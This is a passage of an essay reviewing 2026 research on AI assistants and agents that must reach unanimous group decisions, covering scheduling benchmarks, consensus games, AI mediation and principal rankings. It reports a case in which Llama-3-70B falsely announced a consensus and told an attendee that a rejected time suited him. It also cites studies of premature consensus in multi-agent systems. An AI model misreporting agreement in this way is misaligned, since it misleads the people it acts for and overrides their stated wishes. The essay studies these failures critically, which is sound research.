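Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 language models on tasks with several users. Their meeting task comes close to requiring unanimity, since the time must suit every required attendee. Another language model plays the attendees in all 216 scenarios. In half of the scenarios, the attendees state their full availability at the start, and in the other half they hold back some constraints until the assistant asks.

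The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 80.1% of cases, compared with 69.4% for Claude Sonnet 5, 68.5% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 22.9% for the much older Llama-3-70B. Most models did worse when attendees withheld information, and GLM-5.3's success rate fell from 85.2% to 75.0%.

Conflict between the attendees explains few of these failures. Yang and colleagues reran the task for four models with a single organizer who spoke for everyone and answered from the same calendars, and success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. With full disclosure, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 63.0% to 94.4%, so at least 94% of those scenarios must have had a suitable time. The model missed it in nearly a third of them when the attendees spoke for themselves.

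As groups grew from 2 to 20 users, success fell substantially and conversations took more turns. Some of that decline would probably occur even with a perfect scheduler. If there are ten possible times and each person is independently free for 70% of them, two people almost always share a free time, but five do in only 84% of cases and ten in 25%. The success rates also depend on which model plays the attendees. When Yang and colleagues used a different one, success fell by 3 to 28 points for the three assistants they retested.

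Unanimous agreement is also easy to reach on a meeting time, because people who say they are free on Wednesday usually lose little if the meeting is held then. Pia, by contrast, loses her quiet if the housemates build a study.

### Announcing an agreement that does not exist

One failure in the meeting task is the opposite of paralysis. Llama-3-70B was scheduling a meeting for six people and proposed Wednesday at 10:30. Rupert replied that he could only do 11:00 or 14:00 that day because of system maintenance. Oliver offered 11:00 or 13:00. The model then announced a consensus on 10:30, told Rupert that the time worked for him too, and finalized the meeting. It never asked the other four about 11:00, which suited both Rupert and Oliver.

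An inertia rule does not protect against this if the assistant decides whether everyone has agreed. The problem is common when models work in groups. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identified premature consensus in 1,913 of the 2,677 conversations with a faulty group decision. In some, the group appeared to agree while a real disagreement remained. A designer can reduce the risk by asking each principal to confirm the exact final proposal and having ordinary software, instead of the language model, count the confirmations.

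### Groups of models that must agree

In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), every agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50 and sees what the others propose. The group succeeds if all the agents agree on one of the starting numbers within 50 rounds. The agents have no stake in which number is chosen, so a convention such as "take the highest" would let them agree almost at once.

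In 600 runs without saboteurs, Berdoz and colleagues found that agents reached a valid consensus only 41.6% of the time. The rate was 46.6% for groups of four and 33.3% for groups of sixteen. Most failures were timeouts, so a group can end in inaction even without any conflict of interest. But the study used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller in 15.8%, which suggests that much of the problem was a lack of ability.

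A later test with a stronger model supports this. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) gave 36 agents 50 rounds to agree on red or blue. Half the agents preferred red and half preferred blue. An agent earned £0.20 if all 36 chose its favorite, £0.15 if all chose the other color, and nothing if they failed to agree. Agents could see only their neighbors' choices. Six openly available models reached consensus in 165 of 2,160 games (7.6%), while ChatGPT 5.6-sol reached it in 129 of 180 (72%). In comparable experiments, people succeeded between 18% and 95% of the time, depending on the conditions.

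| How the agents were connected | ChatGPT 5.6-sol, no messages | ChatGPT 5.6-sol, messages to neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| A few well-connected hubs | 28 of 30 games | 30 of 30 |
| Local ties with some long-distance links | 23 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Nine tight clusters of four | 0 of 30 | 18 of 30 |

This game requires unanimity among agents with competing interests, but they get nothing if they fail to agree, so every agent prefers either color to the default. Even an agent that gives way is £0.15 better off. The agents are in the same position as the university department that dreads losing its post. The game doesn't show what they would do if some of them preferred the default.

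Jones and colleagues also varied how much the agents' preferences overlapped. When the open models could message only their neighbors and preferences were evenly split, they never reached consensus in 180 games. When 31 of the 36 agents preferred blue, they reached consensus 26 times, always on blue. Group size had a less predictable effect. When messages reached everyone, the open models agreed in 29 of 180 games with 20 agents and in 63 of 180 with 36, the reverse of the pattern that Berdoz and colleagues found.

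Work by De Marzo, Castellano and García, which *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reexamines, offers a reason why stronger models manage larger groups. Let m be one opinion's lead, from −1 if everyone rejects it to 1 if everyone holds it. An agent that sees the others' opinions adopts this one with probability

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function and β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. The average lead in the next round is then tanh(βm), which is close to βm when m is small. A small lead therefore grows only if β is greater than one. For some models, β drops below one as the group gets larger, which sets a limit on the size of group that can reach consensus. That limit tends to be higher for models that score better on a standard test of knowledge.

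Agents that copy the majority can reach unanimity without meeting anyone's interests. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took records of people discussing a logic puzzle and gave each participant's initial answer to an AI agent. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, the humans reached full agreement 51.1% of the time, compared with 85.2% for the agents and 95.6% for agents using a reasoning mode. On a reworded version of the puzzle, the reasoning agents agreed in nearly every group, and in 74% of groups they agreed on a wrong answer. An experiment that used AI agents in place of human principals could therefore badly underestimate paralysis.

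An experiment could overestimate decision paralysis. In the negotiations in *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026), models using their built-in reasoning reached agreement in none of 135 runs. With an added aid that the paper calls a ledger, and otherwise the same rules, they reached agreement in 141 of 180 runs. Repeated negotiations in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) ended in agreement between 31% and 53% of the time, depending on the setup. Differences this large between setups make it hard to treat any one rate as a property of AI agents in general.

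### How much communication agreement takes

An assistant also has to learn what its principals think, and the cost of this grows with the group. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, considers N agents, both human and AI, who have to agree about M objectives. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a score from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages. They agree once their estimates of each objective's expected score are within ε of one another, with a probability above 1 − δ. Nayebi proves that in the worst case they must exchange at least on the order of

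M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits, however intelligent they are. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. If every principal brings k objectives of their own, M is n times k, and the minimum grows roughly with k·n³. Ten times as many principals would then need about a thousand times as much communication.

That is steep, but it is much gentler than the exponential decline in unanimous improvements under independent preferences. Nayebi also proves that perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power can always agree eventually. The number of messages they need is at most on the order of

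M·N²·D + M³·N⁷/(ε²δ²),

where D is the number of possible states. For agents with limited computing power, the time guaranteed to be enough grows exponentially with D, which could make agreement impractical on complicated questions.

Nayebi recommends choosing a small set of objectives that everyone can accept, or ranking the objectives by priority. This reduces the communication needed, but somebody has to decide which of Pia's concerns to leave out. The theorems also concern only what people believe about each objective, and principals disagree about more than that. Nora and Pia could agree exactly on how noisy the study would be and still disagree about whether to build it.

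### Whether an AI mediator can produce unanimity

Tessler and colleagues (2024) built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a group of around five people writes down their opinion on a political or social question. The machine drafts several statements of the group's common ground, predicts how each member would rank them, and selects one with a voting rule. The members then criticize the statement, and the machine revises it.

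The 5,734 participants in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were also less divided after the process, whereas groups that only shared their opinions were not. The AI therefore brought views closer together, which should make unanimous improvements more common, since they are more common when preferences are more correlated.

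However, the study didn't ask groups to approve a change that would leave some members worse off. People lose nothing by endorsing a statement about common ground if it has no consequences. The voting rule that selects the statement also doesn't require unanimity. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) objects that this rule can override a minority to satisfy a slight majority, and seeks one that guarantees minorities some influence. In the actual discussions, minorities seem to have done fairly well. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the first statements gave minority views weight in proportion to their numbers, and the revised statements gave them more than proportional weight.

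Larger groups would need more of everyone's time, because people still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that people delegate this work to AI representatives. Shao's results are a reason for caution, since representatives might reach an agreement that the people they represent would have refused.

### Ranking principals, and what happens between equals

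Developers of deployed assistants mostly avoid the unanimity problem by ranking principals. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to operators (the businesses that build products on Claude), and then to users, though the order isn't strict. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec put OpenAI's own rules first, then developers' instructions, then users' instructions.

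Models follow such rankings fairly well. In another of Yang and colleagues' tests, each user had a numbered authority level, and the model was supposed to follow the user with the highest. When requests conflicted, GLM-5.3's accuracy in carrying out instructions fell only from 94.2% to 91.2%, and GPT-5.6-Sol's from 94.2% to 86.8%. The researchers also gave the most authority to interns and other junior staff, explaining that authority depended on who owned the task. Three of the four models did as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points, which suggests that it relied partly on job titles.

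A ranking doesn't help the four housemates because they are all users. Anthropic's constitution lets an operator give users authority over different matters, such as one over a project's design and another over its budget. Similarly, each housemate could control their own bedroom, but that would leave the spare room undecided. Under the Model Spec, a later instruction replaces an earlier one of equal rank. This is sensible when one person changes their mind, but among four people it means that Nora can order a desk, Pia can cancel it, and the outcome depends on who wrote last.

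The question already matters in practice, because OpenAI introduced group chats for up to 20 people in ChatGPT in November 2025. Yang and colleagues point out that the interfaces they tested had no separate role for each user. The researchers' software therefore had to combine everyone's messages into one user turn, with names attached, and the models had to keep track of who wanted what from the text alone.

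*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) proposes a standard that specifies what happens when equals can't agree. It is a protocol for AI agents that work for different people on something they share, such as a family's holiday plan or a team's code. Each agent announces what it intends to change, and a coordinator looks for overlaps. If two plans conflict and nobody resolves the conflict in time, the protocol freezes the disputed part, blocking new changes to it. This is in effect an inertia rule with the current state as the default. To limit paralysis, the parties can refer a conflict to an arbiter they have accepted in advance. The main benchmark measured the time the protocol saved in a code review by three agents, so it doesn't show how often real disputes would end in a freeze.

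### The missing experiment

The three tests that come closest to a unanimity rule each leave out something important.

| Test | Group sizes | Overlap in preferences | What happens without agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, meetings | 2 to 20 | not varied separately | no meeting |
| Berdoz and colleagues | 4 to 16 | no preferences | the game is lost |
| Jones and colleagues | 20 or 36 | even split, or 5 against 31 | nobody is paid |

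In all three, failing to agree is bad for everyone or matters to no one, so none of them includes a principal like Pia, who would rather keep the default.

A better experiment would use human principals and pay them according to the option their group ends up with. The researchers would set the payments, so they would know exactly who prefers what. Each group would have a default, ten alternatives and an assistant that follows the inertia rule. The researchers would vary three things:

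- **Group size:** two, four or eight people.
- **Overlap:** payments that are independent, that have a correlation of 1/2, or that divide a fixed total.
- **Default:** middling for everyone, bad for everyone, or one member's favorite.

That makes 27 combinations. With 20 groups in each, the experiment would need 2,520 people, less than half the number in the Habermas Machine study.

The share of groups with an alternative that everyone prefers to the default can be calculated without running the experiment. With eight people and a middling default, the share is 4% if payments are independent and 69% if their correlation is 1/2. If each person prefers 90% of the alternatives to the default, the share is above 99% even with independent payments. An assistant that follows the rule can act at most this often, and the experiment would measure how much less often it acts with real groups.

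When a group stays with the default, the researchers could tell whether no improvement existed, the assistant overlooked one, or somebody refused a change that would have paid them more. They could also count how often the assistant claimed consent it didn't have. If the assistant could see the payments in half of the groups and had to ask about them in the other half, the researchers could compare the two halves to measure how much agreement is lost because people conceal what they want.

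Further versions could let the assistant amend the alternatives or arrange side payments, and could replace unanimity with a three-quarters rule. Groups could also make several decisions in a row, with each choice becoming the next default for some groups and the original default returning every time for others. If groups refused improvements more often when each choice became the next default, that would be evidence for the kind of strategic veto that keeps Ruth and Sam from replacing their chief executive.
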